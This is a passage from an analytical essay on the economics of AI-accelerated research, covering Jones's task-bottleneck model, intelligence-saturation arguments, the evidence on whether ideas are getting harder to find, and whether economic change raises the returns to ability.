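The last column also gives the marginal return at each stage. After a hundredfold improvement, making the machines another 1% better speeds up progress by only 0.05%, because the laboratory now spends nearly all its money on people.

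AI is only one kind of machine, however. If it does half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges does the rest, infinitely good AI saves 6 of the 36 weeks and a sixth of the budget. Spending that money on the remaining tasks cuts their time from 30 weeks to 25, so the work goes 1.44 times as fast (36/25).

Jones points out that accelerations much smaller than tenfold would still matter greatly. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a 1.44-fold increase, would multiply living standards by nearly 50 over 150 years, compared with about 15 at the lower rate.

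Such a large gain would require growth to stay at the higher rate, though. Jones says that a surge in AI will probably have larger effects at first than in the long run, because φ appears to be below 1. In the long run, the stock of knowledge is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). With Charles Jones's estimate of φ = −2 for the American economy, a single 1.44-fold increase in research input would eventually leave knowledge only 13% higher than without it. For growth to stay high, research input would have to keep rising faster than before, but AI that is already infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks can't supply any further increase.

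### Handing over human tasks

The limits rise quickly if AI also takes over work that people do now. Suppose machines are infinitely good and take over 25% of the human tasks in the 36-week project, leaving 18 weeks of human work. The remaining tasks used to get half of the budget and now get all of it, so they take 9 weeks. The project goes 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, 2.4 weeks of work remain, with 15 times their original budget. The project then takes about a day, 225 times as fast as before.

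The results also depend heavily on θ. With machines at a third of spending, Jones's formula gives these upper limits on the acceleration:

| θ | AI takes over no human tasks | 25% of them | 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| −¼ | 7.6 | 32 | about 760,000 |
| −½ | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| −2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 |
| −∞ | 1.5 | 2 | 15 |

Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his threshold for "transformative" AI because growth rose by roughly that much in the Industrial Revolution. At θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of the tasks humans do before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however capable it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines also have to become about a hundred times as productive. At 80%, about ten times is enough. (Both productivity figures assume that machines already do half of all tasks.) So Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of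 copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate, would miss the threshold if more than half of what researchers do couldn't be done on a computer.

Having machines do more tasks without making them more productive also has a limited effect. If machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending, then at θ = −1 they must cost a quarter as much as people for the same amount of work. Having equally productive machines do all the tasks would multiply the rate of progress by only 2.25. But once they do, no human tasks remain to limit progress in the model, so doubling the machines' productivity doubles the rate of progress.

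This weakens Vinding's argument from computers. If machines become very good at a limited set of tasks, the model predicts a modest effect on growth, which is roughly what he observes. But it also predicts that the effect grows rapidly as the last human tasks are automated. At θ = −1, automating 99% of human tasks instead of 90% raises the limit another hundredfold. Slow growth during the first decades of computing is therefore poor evidence about what happens near full automation. It is better evidence that full automation is a long way off, since people still do so many of the tasks.

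Jones suggests measuring AI's current share with benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually graded tasks. The best AI system in the 2025 study scored 21%. That result is old by AI standards, and replicating a paper doesn't include deciding what to study.

The 225 figure also depends on the generous assumption that 15 times as much money makes the remaining human tasks go 15 times as fast. That might be true of interviewing patients, but extra staff can't shorten the wait to see whether a treatment still works after two weeks. If 2.4 weeks of the project can't be shortened, it goes 15 times as fast instead of 225. Specialists' wages would also rise if every laboratory tried to hire 15 times as many of them at once. Jones keeps wages fixed because research is only about 3% of the economy.

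Finally, faster research in one field doesn't speed up the whole economy by the same amount. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck", because slow tasks limit research within each field and slow industries limit the economy's total output. Cheaper software doesn't make up for expensive housing, and people cured of heart disease can still die of cancer or dementia. To make growth ten times faster, AI would therefore have to overcome the bottlenecks in most fields, not only in those that suit it best.

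### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The best-known figure for θ comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They studied teams of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields and estimated how the impact of a team's work depends on its members' individual records. Their estimate of θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. If one member's usual impact is 9 and the other's is 1, a θ of −1 predicts an impact of 1.8 for the pair, much closer to the weaker member's.

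Jones acknowledges in a footnote that this study varied the people and not the machines. He thinks the same principles apply, but there are reasons for doubt. Two co-authors may do much the same tasks, so their results don't necessarily show what happens when one task speeds up and another doesn't. A distinguished scientist may also save her best ideas for distinguished collaborators, which would make mixed teams look worse than they are. The estimate makes it plausible that people hold one another back, but it leaves open whether slow people hold back fast machines to the same degree.

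Jones also gives arguments that don't depend on teams. Under Amdahl's law, a computer program's overall speed is the harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, which corresponds to θ = −1. The law holds because the parts run one after another, so it applies to research only to the extent that research tasks do too. θ can't be above zero where one mistake ruins everything, as in designing a rocket.

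He also asks whether progress explodes when one important task becomes vastly easier. He estimates that inverting one large matrix for a regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor. This is weaker evidence about θ than it seems. If regressions had taken up a tenth of research spending, making them free would have made economics progress 1.2 times as fast at θ = −1 and only 1.7 times as fast at θ = −¼. Neither would have looked like an explosion. Also, economists before computers asked questions that didn't require inverting large matrices, so nobody knows how slow today's economics would be without computers.

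*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers more direct evidence for one field, AI research. It estimates how easily AI companies can substitute more thinking for computing power in experiments, and the reverse. The result depends almost entirely on the model. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, which corresponds to a θ above zero and no bottleneck. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with a θ far below −1. The data on wages and research computing are also limited, so the study doesn't settle whether computing power is a bottleneck.

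This uncertainty matters because AI research might seem to be the easiest case. Jones expects superintelligence to achieve most in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. But improving AI takes more than writing software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training and data among the inputs that could run short. A thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips would spend much of their time waiting to use it.

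The choice of θ can matter more than any of the data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from nearly the same statistic as Jones, that labour makes up about 70% of research spending, but predicts that AI will bring enormous acceleration. It assumes AI can do the thinking that researchers now do, and it combines thinking with physical inputs by a geometric average, which means θ = 0. The table compares this with θ = −1, ignoring duplicated work.

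| Increase in thinking | Research input at θ = 0 | Research input at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 25 times | 7 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 16,000 times | 11 times |

The two assumptions give results that differ by a factor of less than four for a hundredfold increase, but completely different results for a millionfold increase. No past change in research has been large enough to show which assumption is right.

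### The economy's physical half

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. One of them studies AI and the other is an economist. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which covers everything that requires a body or a machine on the spot. Surgery and classroom teaching are physical in this sense, although both take a lot of thought. If P is the output of the physical sector and I the output of the intelligence sector, total output is

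Y = (τ·P^ρ + (1 − τ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ corresponds to θ in Jones's model. If ρ is below zero, the sectors are complements. Kording and Marinescu's baseline value of ρ is about −⅔, which implies a slightly weaker bottleneck than θ = −1.

If the sectors have equal weight and physical output is held fixed, ten times as much intelligence multiplies total output by 2.1, a hundred times as much by 2.6, and an infinite amount by 2.8. Kording and Marinescu call this "saturation". They compare intelligence to the control of an arm or an excavator. Better control reduces wasted movement, but once no movement is wasted, moving more earth requires a bigger excavator.

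Physical output doesn't stay fixed, however. P rises as workers replaced by AI move into physical jobs and companies keep investing. American capital input grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. Once intelligence is abundant, total output grows at about the same rate as physical output, so in this model there is a limit to what thinking can add by itself but no ceiling on the economy.

The weakest part of the model is the value of ρ, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu take it from estimates of how easily American manufacturers substitute machinery for labour, reasoning that machinery resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input. But many factory workers do physical work, so the estimate partly measures how easily one physical input replaces another. If ρ were +½ instead, a hundredfold increase in intelligence would raise output 30-fold, and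 further increases would keep raising it without limit.

They support their assumption with the record of earlier technology. The price of computing power fell exponentially for decades, but information technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. Surveys of American adults in 2024 found that generative AI saved 1.4% of working time across the whole workforce. Both findings are consistent with saturation, but also with the technology having taken over only a few tasks so far. School closures during the COVID-19 pandemic are better evidence that the two sectors are complements, at least in education. Pupils could still get teaching materials but had lost the classroom, and they learned less.

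### Ways around the bottlenecks

Amodei's expectation that intelligence will find ways around other limits can mean several things, and each changes a different part of these models. The 36-week project shows how much each might be worth. Suppose human tasks take 24 weeks, AI takes 6 and laboratory instruments take 6, and that AI then becomes infinitely good. At θ = −1, with the savings spent on the remaining tasks, the results are:

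| Change, in addition to infinitely good AI | Human work left | Instrument work left | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.4 times |
| Instruments become four times as productive | 24 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Simulation replaces half of the instrument tasks | 24 | 3 | 1.8 |
| AI takes over half of the human tasks | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 12 | 1.5 | 7 |
| All three, and AI takes over the other human tasks too | 0 | 1.5 | 576 |

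(The weeks are those needed before the laboratory moves its savings to the remaining tasks. Instruments that are four times as productive only halve their time, because the laboratory also spends half as much on them.)

Enabling machines to do more kinds of tasks helps most, because people account for most of the time and money. It increases the share of tasks done by machines but doesn't change θ. Making more copies of an AI only makes the tasks it already does cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this difference in a model of AI research, where better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. At θ = −1, once machines are very productive, research input is inversely proportional to the square of that human-only share. If φ is also −1, a fixed number of human researchers can keep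 knowledge growing exponentially only if the share halves each time knowledge doubles. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which would make this condition harder to meet.

New tools can also create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Jones's paper, describes how computers transformed important calculations in particle physics while people still did a large share of the important tasks. People may have to check an AI's output, at least until it can check itself reliably. Law or custom also reserves some tasks for people. An AI isn't allowed to approve its own drug, however intelligent it is, though it could shorten the process by helping to design clinical trials that need fewer patients.

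Better robots and instruments raise the productivity of the machine tasks that AI can't do itself, which is P in Kording and Marinescu's model. The recent record is not very encouraging, since the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year, while the price of a given AI task has lately halved about every six months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will change this by setting off an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained speed-up in industrial growth. That would relieve the physical shortage, but only after someone had built the first new factories, which they could do only as fast as existing factories could supply them.

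Replacing experiments with simulation moves tasks from instruments to AI. This increases AI's share of the machine tasks in Jones's model, and makes the two sectors better substitutes in Kording and Marinescu's, which raises ρ. Simulation works well where scientists already know the underlying equations. Aircraft designers test far fewer wings in wind tunnels than they did before computers could simulate airflow. Even so, Boeing took seven years to deliver the first 787 after launching the programme in 2004, compared with four years for the 767, launched in 1978, largely because its suppliers had trouble making the 787's parts and Boeing had trouble fitting them together. In much of biology, scientists don't yet know the equations well enough to trust a simulation, so they need experiments to find out where it goes wrong.

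## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

If each discovery makes the next one harder, a constant amount of research should bring ever slower progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the American economy, and found it nearly everywhere (*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, 2020). Clancy's review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reports considerable agreement about what the data show. Economists disagree mainly about the cause, and under some of the proposed explanations ideas are not getting harder to find.

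### Measuring the productivity of research

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate the effective number by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives how many of them the budget could hire. Without this adjustment, a laboratory that doubled its budget only to keep up with salaries would seem to be doing twice as much research. The spending includes equipment, so the effective number measures research effort rather than headcount.

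"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" studies single products because figures for a whole economy can mislead. If the number of products and the number of researchers both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves just as fast. But the economy now employs twice as many researchers for the same growth rate, so research looks half as productive even though improving a product has become no harder.

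The table shows some of the study's results. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find* (Bui, 2025), a set of lecture slides on the study, reproduces the results in detail.

| What the research improved | Increase in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18 times | −6.8% |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (seed research only) | 23 times | −9.9% |
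| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 5.3 times | −6.2% |
| Wheat yields (with crop protection) | 2.0 times | −3.3% |
| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1.7 times | +1.3% |
| Survival from cancer (effort counted in papers) | 3.5 times | −0.6% |
| Survival from cancer (effort counted in clinical trials) | 14 times | −5.1% |
| Survival from heart disease (clinical trials) | 24 times | −7.2% |
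| Sales of 469 listed companies, over three decades | 3.8 times | −11.1% |
| American economy since the 1930s | 23 times | −5.1% |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout the period, or roughly 35% growth a year, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as much research at the end as at the beginning. The size of the decline in research productivity depends on whose research is counted and how output is measured. The decline is 347-fold for Intel alone, but only fivefold when output is measured by the chip industry's total factor productivity instead of transistor counts and equipment makers' research is left out.

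Crops are similar. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that yields of the four main American crops have grown by 1.5% a year since 1960, while research productivity has fallen by 4 to 6% a year. Cotton is an exception if research effort includes work on pesticides and other crop protection, because effort measured that way rose by a smaller factor than the growth rate of cotton yields did.

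The medical figures are less reliable. Bloom and colleagues had no data on research spending by disease, so they counted published papers or clinical trials to measure research effort. If scientists now publish more papers for the same amount of work, counting papers exaggerates the growth in effort. For cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall.

The company figures show the steepest decline, but I would expect part of it in any sample of this kind, because companies that stay in the data for three decades grow older, and older companies usually grow more slowly whatever their researchers do. In the much broader Census of Manufacturing, research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, or by 6.0% if one counts scientists instead of dividing spending by wages.

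Bui raises another possible source of bias, the study's concentration on established technologies. A technology near the top of its S-curve will show falling returns even if research on its successor is going well. The economy-wide figure avoids this problem because it includes new industries, but it may reflect growth in the number of products. The single-product figures aren't affected by that growth, but they leave out new industries. Since each kind of evidence addresses the other's weakness, together they make a stronger case for the decline than either would alone.

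### The cost of the next doubling

In the idea production function, research productivity is δ·A^(φ−1), where A is the stock of knowledge, so every 1% increase in A lowers research productivity by about (1 − φ)%. Dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of A therefore gives an estimate of 1 − φ. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is about 3.1 for the American economy, so φ is about −2.1. At that value, each doubling of A takes about 8.6 times (2^3.1) as much research as the last.

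Research effort has grown by an average of 4.3% a year since the 1930s. At that rate, it takes 50 years to become 8.6 times as large, which is the increase needed to double productivity. If that growth slowed to 1% a year, each doubling would take about 215 years. The estimate is sensitive to small differences in productivity growth. Bui's slides use a rounded 1.5% a year and get an estimate of 3.4 instead of 3.1, which raises the research effort needed for each doubling from 8.6 to 10.6 times that needed for the last.

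For chips, 1 − φ is only about 0.2, because research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while transistor density grew by 35% a year. Each doubling of density took about 15% more research than the one before, which compounded to a factor of 18 over the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. By this measure, progress has been far easier to sustain in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. That may explain why companies kept increasing chip research so quickly.

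Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the standard used to compare research productivity over time. By that standard, research stays equally productive only if the same effort keeps producing the same *percentage* improvement, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. One could equally ask whether a researcher adds as much in absolute terms as her predecessors did.

Measuring progress in absolute gains instead of percentage growth reverses the result for chips. A chip held about three million times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, so a researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as a researcher in 1971. The result for the whole economy changes much less. Productivity (A) had grown by about 1.65% a year, so the absolute gain per researcher fell by about 3.5% a year instead of 5.1%. The medical results stay the same because Bloom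 and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved, which is already an absolute gain.

### Errors in the measurements

Official statistics may miss much of what research now produces, such as free online services, but they would have to miss an enormous amount to overturn the finding that research productivity has fallen. If productivity grew by 2% a year in the 1930s, a 23-fold increase in research at constant research productivity would now produce growth of 46% a year. Bloom and colleagues note that research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years in most of their cases, so the true growth rate would have to double just as often for research productivity to stay constant. A measurement error that stays the same size from year to year therefore hardly affects the result.

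A smaller error in measuring growth could still explain part of the decline. Since the 1930s, research productivity in the American economy has fallen by a factor of about 41. Most of this is because research effort rose 23-fold. The rest is due to slower growth, equivalent to a fall from 2% to about 1.1% a year. Suppose the statistics now understate growth by a full percentage point more than they did in the 1930s. Then growth hasn't slowed, but research productivity has still fallen by a factor of about 22, or 4.2% a year.

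Statistics on research effort have the opposite problem, because they probably miss a larger share of early research than of recent research. Someone who improved a machine in a workshop in 1935 probably didn't appear in any research budget. For chips, Bloom and colleagues tried to reduce this error by including early companies that no longer exist, such as Fairchild. If the economy-wide figures missed half of all research in the 1930s and miss none now, effort has risen 11.5-fold instead of 23-fold, which again roughly halves the fall in research productivity.

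### A less selective profession

A laboratory employs ten excellent researchers, who each have ten good ideas a year. It then hires thirty more, who each have about three and a third. It now has four times the staff and twice the ideas, so ideas per researcher have halved, even though none of the original ten finds research any harder.

Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that as American research expanded, it had to recruit people with less talent for it, because people who are unusually good at research tend to enter it first. Ekerdt and Wu can't observe this talent directly, so they model workers as choosing the job that suits their abilities and pays them best. They fit the model to earnings in research and other skilled work, including those of people who move between the two.

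Ekerdt and Wu estimate from American data for 1960 to 2021 that selection halved the ability of the average researcher, so the true factor by which research productivity fell is half the published one. If published research productivity fell eightfold, for example, it would have fallen fourfold for a researcher of constant ability. A halving over 61 years is a decline of only 1.1% a year. Subtracting that from the 5.1% yearly decline in research productivity for the whole economy would lower 1 − φ from 3.1 to about 2.4, so each doubling would take a little over five times as much research as the last, instead of 8.6 times.

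They also have evidence that doesn't rely on the model. Two long-running surveys recorded the aptitude test scores of Americans who were young in 1979 and in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more spread-out scores, while other workers' scores showed no such change.

Patent citations show a similar pattern. After adjusting for the year of the patent, Ekerdt and Wu find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The comparison covers only the first ten years of each career, but they warn that it still can't fully separate ability from experience. If the burden of knowledge has made early experience less useful, newer inventors would do worse even with the same talent. The main estimate also has a weakness, because it infers ability from pay, which may be a poor guide to what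 a researcher contributes.

Ekerdt and Wu call the effect transitional in their November 2024 draft. Researchers can't become a larger share of the workforce forever, and once the share stops rising, average ability stops falling for this reason. Projecting the past decline forward would then overstate how much research future progress will require. But even if selection halved average ability, the statistics miss a full percentage point of recent growth, and they also missed half of early research, research productivity in the American economy would still have fallen more than fivefold since the 1930s, or about 2.3% a year.

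### From patents to growth

The explanations so far are based on the assumption that a fall in growth per researcher is evidence about research. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares research to a gas pedal. If a driver presses harder and the car doesn't speed up, the engine may have reached diminishing returns, but there could be other causes.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) look for the problem by studying two steps between research and growth separately. Using the patents of all American firms over 45 years, they examine how many patents firms get from their research and how much firms grow when they patent more.

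The link between research and patents hasn't weakened much, and neither has the link between patents and growth. Patents per unit of research have increased, and a 1% increase in research brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in output per worker, and the difference has stayed fairly steady. The part of growth that patenting doesn't explain has declined.

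Suppose a typical firm once grew by 3% a year, of which 1 point came with its patents and 2 from everything else. It now does the same amount of research but grows by 1.5%, still with 1 point from patents. Someone who divides growth by research effort will conclude that research is half as productive, although it contributes as much to growth as before. On this account, the difficulty of finding new ideas explains little or none of the slowdown in firms' growth.

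*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Washington think tank EIG, suggests what might explain the rest. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading firms to others. The labour force has grown more slowly since the 1970s, which reduces the number of new firms. Large companies may also use political connections to hold back competitors, although Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone couldn't explain the loss of dynamism. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests more generally that ideas may have become harder to sell.

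Patents may be a poor measure of ideas, since companies take out some of them mainly to obstruct competitors. Fort and colleagues reasonably answer that if patents had come to reflect fewer real ideas, their link with growth should have weakened. But they measure that link by comparing firms with one another, and a firm can use a patent to take customers from a competitor without adding much to the economy. Firms also grow by using ideas that other people developed. If those ideas became scarcer, every firm would grow more slowly regardless of its own patents, and the loss would show up in the part of growth that patents don't explain.

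This account also can't explain the results for individual technologies. Slow sales and a shortage of new firms may reduce a company's growth, but they don't reduce the number of transistors that a given amount of research can fit on a chip, or shorten the lives of cancer patients in clinical trials. Fort and colleagues' findings therefore strongly challenge the company results and part of the economy-wide result, but only weakly challenge the results for chips, crops and medicine.

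If patents are as closely linked to growth as they ever were, more ideas should add about as much growth as before, starting from a lower base. EIG therefore goes further than the evidence when it infers that even millions of artificial geniuses might not produce a boom, because their ideas would meet the same barriers.

### Disruptive papers and patents

Patent counts give a breakthrough and a minor refinement equal weight. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to distinguish the two in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), a *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which assumes that a disruptive work makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later researchers cite it without citing the works it cited.

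To calculate the index for a paper, one collects all the later works that cite the paper or any of its references. Let a be the number that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The index is

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

The CD index measures how far a paper or patent displaces the earlier work it builds on. It runs from −1, when every later work that cites a paper also cites its sources, to 1, when none of them do. Park, Leahey and Funk measured it five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by almost 100% in the physical sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell by between 79% and 92%, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the averages fell mainly because the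 number of other works grew.

Changes in citation habits alone can lower the index. Suppose 30 later papers cite only a given paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references. The index is 0.2. If authors start writing longer reference lists, and 15 of the 30 add a citation to one of the older works, the index falls to −0.1, although the paper is as important as before. Reference lists did get longer over the period, and Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that this makes comparisons across decades unreliable.

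Missing data cause a larger problem. If a database records no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, so b and c are both zero and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) found many such entries, mostly for documents that did contain references. These entries made up a shrinking share of the data over time. A plotting error had left them out of the published graphs of how scores were distributed, but they were still included in the averages. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to the disappearance of these false maximum scores.

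The patent data had a related gap. The original study left out citations to patents from before 1976, so early patents seemed to have fewer predecessors than they did. When Macher, Rutzer and Weder restored those citations in 2024, the decline became much smaller.

Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains when they exclude works without recorded references. A small real decline is possible, but the figures of 92 and 100% shouldn't count as evidence that discovery has become harder. Even a correct index would be a weak measure of research productivity, because a paper that builds usefully on earlier work gets a low score.

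### Knowledge in a straight line

In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024), Kang, Fu and colleagues, including Funk, tried to measure the total amount of knowledge instead. They analysed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020. The number of publications grew exponentially, but their index of knowledge grew roughly linearly, both overall and within individual fields.

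The index measures how much order citations create among papers. As a simplified example, take 1,024 equally cited papers. Finding a particular one takes ten yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the number of possibilities. Suppose the papers form 32 groups of 32, and papers cite only others in their own group. Someone who follows a citation already knows the group and needs only five questions to identify the paper. The citation structure therefore saves five questions, or five bits of information. Kang and colleagues calculate this saving for the whole network by subtracting its entropy with the citation structure (five bits in the example) from its entropy without it (ten bits), and they treat the result as the amount of knowledge.

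Taken literally, the result means that knowledge grows by the same amount every year while research effort grows exponentially, so the effort needed for each further unit of knowledge also grows exponentially. That is a steeper rise than any fixed φ implies, and it is close to what a soft ceiling would look like.

But bits are a logarithmic unit. The entropy of N papers can't exceed log₂N, which is about 27.7 bits for 213 million papers, and doubling the number of papers raises this maximum by only one bit. So when the number of papers grows exponentially, the maximum grows only linearly. The index could have grown more slowly than that, but it couldn't have kept growing exponentially, whatever scientists discovered. Steady gains on a logarithmic scale, such as Elo ratings in chess, are compatible with exponential gains in the underlying quantity.

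Kang and colleagues offer one check that doesn't depend on the index. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof. This suggests that mathematics hasn't become dramatically harder or easier, but the sample is small and leaves out unproved conjectures. There are also many more mathematicians than in 1960, so each could be achieving less even if proofs take as long as they did then.

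Their finding that progress is uneven may be more useful. By their measure, about 9% of publications account for about 91% of knowledge. Growth in a field also tends to change pace around major breakthroughs, with long steady periods in between. If that is right, the average paper is a poor guide to the value of the best research, and the huge increase in the number of papers is a poor guide to how fast knowledge is growing.

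### Costlier progress and the value of ability

Evidence from chips, crops and medicine shows that many kinds of progress probably require more research than they used to, even if the economy-wide figure of 8.6 is too high. This doesn't imply that more capable researchers are less valuable.

Suppose an outstanding chip designer in 1971 did the work of three ordinary ones. If chip research became 18 times harder for everyone, her successor would still do the work of three. Bloom and colleagues average over all researchers, so their figures can't show whether this ratio rose or fell. It could have risen, as in the example of a problem with many steps, where the more able thinker's relative advantage grows while everyone's chance of success falls.

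As further progress takes more research, a given improvement in thinking can also save more work. A method that makes all researchers 10% more productive reduces the research needed for a doubling by about 9%. If one doubling takes a million researcher-years and the next takes 8.6 million, the method saves about 91,000 researcher-years on the first and 780,000 on the second. The method is therefore more valuable for the second doubling, provided people still think that doubling is worth the research it takes.

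Chip research evidently continued to pay for itself. By 2014 the industry was spending enough to hire 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, at higher wages, and companies would hardly have spent so much unless they expected to recover the cost. A researcher's percentage contribution to chip density had fallen by about 94%, but the market for chips had grown so much that the smaller contribution was still worth paying for.

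Ekerdt and Wu's explanation also works only if ability strongly affects researchers' productivity. New recruits could halve average productivity only if they were much less productive than existing staff, as in the laboratory whose original staff had three times as many ideas as the newcomers. The more of the measured decline selection explains, the larger the differences in productivity between researchers must be.

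## Whether a changing world pays more for ability

A farmer who grows the same crop on the same land as her grandparents doesn't need to be clever to do it well, because the village worked out the best methods long ago. If a seed company then offers a variety that needs different amounts of water and fertiliser, those methods stop working and she has to work out new ones. On this view, the value of intelligence depends on how fast the world changes, not on how much people already know, so it would fall if technology approached a soft ceiling. Economists have tested this idea with data on pay, with mixed results.

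### Routine and adaptation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, rank jobs by how much adaptation they require. Diagnosing faults in cars may take a lot of training, but the job then changes little, whereas managing a farm or a factory means keeping up with new techniques. In American agriculture, better-educated farmers adopted useful innovations earlier, probably because they were better at picking out promising ideas and so risked less by trying them. Less-educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether a technique worked for their neighbours. Nelson and Phelps concede that part of the pattern may be spurious, since prosperous, forward-looking families could also afford more schooling.

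Theodore Schultz, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied the idea more widely in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974). Growth and modernisation create disequilibria, which are mismatches between what people are doing and what would now serve them best. Schultz thought much of the value of schooling came from helping people notice and correct these mismatches. He had argued in the 1960s that farmers in traditional societies were poor but efficient, because generations of trial and error had left them little to correct.

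Nelson and Phelps give two small models. Let the stock of knowledge, A, grow at a rate g, and let B be the level of technology that people actually use. (The letters differ from theirs.) In the first model, practice lags behind knowledge by w years, and education shortens the lag:

B(t) = A(t − w)

In the second, practice catches up faster when it is further behind, at a speed c that rises with education:

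dB/dt = c·(A − B)

In the long run, B settles at a constant fraction of A, equal to c/(c + g). The table shows how much higher B is if education cuts the lag from ten years to five in the first model, or raises c from 0.1 to 0.2 in the second.

| Growth of knowledge (g) | Gain in the first model | Gain in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% a year | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 2% a year | 10.5% | 9.1% |
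| 4% a year | 22.1% | 16.7% |

These percentages don't depend on the size of A, so a society that knows ten times as much gains the same percentage from faster adoption if its knowledge grows at the same rate. If knowledge stops growing, the gain disappears gradually. With c at 0.1, the gap between practice and knowledge halves about every seven years, so people who adapt quickly would keep an advantage for some decades after discovery ended, and for longer in countries that started far behind.

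A soft ceiling would remove only this part of the value of ability. Nelson and Phelps accept that education can raise output in a routine job indefinitely, even if technology never changes. Technology isn't the only source of change. The rules of chess have hardly changed for centuries, but better players still win because each opponent sets new problems, and a company with clever competitors is in much the same position.

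### Faster and slower economies

*Coping with Change* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2016) compared the pay-off to skill in 32 countries. It used PIAAC, an OECD survey that gave the same tests to at least 5,000 adults in each country. Comparing people of the same sex and work experience, it estimated how much more full-time employees aged 35 to 54 earn per hour when their numeracy score is one standard deviation higher. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average scorer and someone who scores higher than 84% of people.

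The average return was 20%, with a range from about 11% in Greece to 45% in Singapore. (These are differences in logarithms, which understate large gaps, so Singapore's is nearer 58% in ordinary terms.) Hanushek and colleagues compared these returns with each country's growth in output per person from 1990 to 2011, leaving out Indonesia because the survey there covered only Jakarta. After allowing for trade unions and public employment, they found that an extra percentage point of yearly growth was associated with a return to numeracy about 3.3 points higher. That implies a difference of 13 points between Japan, which grew by 0.7% a year, and South Korea, which grew by 4.7%. This is large compared with the average return of 20%.

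The result holds with any one country left out, with only European countries included, and among people in the same industry and occupation. Comparing people within the same industry and occupation halves the overall return to numeracy, since able people often earn more by getting into better-paid kinds of work, but it hardly changes the effect of growth on that return. So the higher returns in fast-growing countries don't come simply from having more of the kinds of jobs that pay for skill.

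Still, the relationship is loose. South Korea grew fastest, but its return of 22% is below the 25% in the United States, which grew much more slowly. Thirty-one countries are also too few to rule out other explanations. For example, letting employers set pay freely may lead to both faster growth and larger rewards for skill. Hanushek and colleagues don't claim to have proved that growth causes the larger rewards.

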